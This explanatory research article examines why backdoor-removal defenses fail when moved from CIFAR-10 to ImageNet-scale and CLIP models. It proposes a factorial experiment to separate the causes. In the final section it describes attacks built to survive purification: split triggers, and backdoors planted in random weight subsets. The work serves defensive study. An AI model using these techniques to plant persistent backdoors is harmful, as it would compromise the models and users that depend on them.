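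Even on CIFAR-10, the choice of learning rate leaves little room for error. When Wu and Wang fine-tuned with 500 clean images, a learning rate of 0.01 lowered ASR by an average of 85 points and accuracy by 3.5. A rate of 0.02 lowered ASR by 95 points and accuracy by 7. The same increase might do much more damage to a 1,000-class network with 13 clean images per class.

Poor settings are therefore a good explanation for why NAD and I-BAU collapsed on ImageNet-1K, where the default settings also ruined models without a backdoor. They explain less well why backdoors survived, since NAD still left most of the BadNets backdoor on ImageNet after retuning. Neither Lukas and Kerschbaum nor Schneider and colleagues tested I-BAU or FST, so retuning might help those methods more.

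Lukas and Kerschbaum also ran a separate search for settings on OpenAI's CLIP checkpoint, fine-tuned on ImageNet. Despite this retuning, with 1% clean data, Pivotal Tuning failed to remove most of the backdoors when the loss of clean accuracy was limited to 2 points, and removing them completely lowered clean accuracy by up to 8 points. More clean data might have fixed this, as it did for ResNet-18.

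### Why the existing comparisons can't settle the question

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K multiplies the number of classes by 100, the pixels per image by 49 and the training images by about 26. Researchers usually also change the network, the settings and the amount of clean data. If residual ASR then rises, the comparison is confounded, because any of these changes could be responsible.

The same poisoning rate has different effects on the two datasets. At 1%, a CIFAR-10 attacker adds 500 mislabeled images to a target class of 5,000, so about 9% of the images with that label are poisoned. An ImageNet-1K attacker adds 12,800 to a class of about 1,280, so the poisoned share is 91%.

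An attack's strength can also depend on the network. Wu and colleagues found that SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally had lower ASRs on VGG19-BN than on two networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. They suggest that these connections amplify the backdoor. A defense may therefore look better on VGG19-BN because the attack was weaker before the defense was applied.

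Lukas and Kerschbaum avoid two of these problems by keeping the network the same and retuning the settings. But they still changed the number of classes, the resolution and the way they planted the backdoor when they moved to ImageNet, and they raised the number of poisoned images for BadNets from 50 to 4,000.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one. It could use the same ImageNet-1K images throughout, with two versions of each factor.

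| Factor | Version closer to CIFAR-10 | Version closer to a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 broad categories | 1,000 classes |
| Image detail | Shrunk to 32 × 32, then enlarged | 224 × 224 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
| Clean data | 10% of the training set | 1% of the training set |
| Settings | Retuned for each model | Copied from CIFAR-10 |

The last two rows compare favorable and unfavorable conditions for the defender. Grouping the classes into broad categories changes the number of labels without changing the images. Enlarging the shrunken images lets both networks take the same input size, and the attacker should add the trigger after enlarging them so that the trigger is also the same for both. Researchers would adjust the number of poisoned images until each model had a base ASR of at least 95%, and stop each defense once accuracy had fallen by 2 points.

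The five factors give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. The effect of clean data, for example, would be the difference between two averages of 16 combinations each:

$$\text{Effect of clean data}=\overline{\text{ASR}}_{1\%}-\overline{\text{ASR}}_{10\%}$$

Researchers should also compute this difference separately for 10 and 1,000 labels, because a shortage of clean data may matter only when there are many classes. If copied settings are the problem, retuning should lower residual ASR or prevent early stops. If missing batch normalization is the problem, the networks should differ mainly under pruning methods. If search is the problem, increasing the number of labels should hurt Neural Cleanse much more than fine-tuning. Testing the effect of the poison count would require a separate experiment, because this one adjusts the count to equalize the attacks.

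Only the first three factors require new backdoored models. Their eight combinations, with three attacks and five random seeds, require 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 models. Testing five defenses under the four combinations of clean data and settings would take 2,400 runs. Abad and colleagues needed an average of about an hour and a half per run. At that rate, the runs would take 150 days of computing, plus time for training and retuning. Testing a carefully chosen half of the combinations could reduce this and still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, as long as interactions among three or more factors were small.

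### Successful repairs of large models

Some defenses have worked on large models, so size alone doesn't make purification impossible. OrthoPurify succeeded on vision-language models with 7 and 8 billion weights, although it requires the original public weights. FST succeeded on a pretrained Swin Transformer but lowered the model's accuracy by more than 5 points.

Small classifiers can also resist repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed two attacks against Pivotal Tuning and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the first, the attacker splits the trigger into eight pieces, trains with one piece per image and uses several at once in the attack. In the second, the attacker controls training and plants the backdoor in a random subset of the weights. Even with 5% clean data, the first attack kept an ASR of at least 35% on both datasets, and the second kept at least 75%. When a defense fails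 against a new attack on a large model, researchers should therefore try the same attack on a small one before attributing the failure to size.
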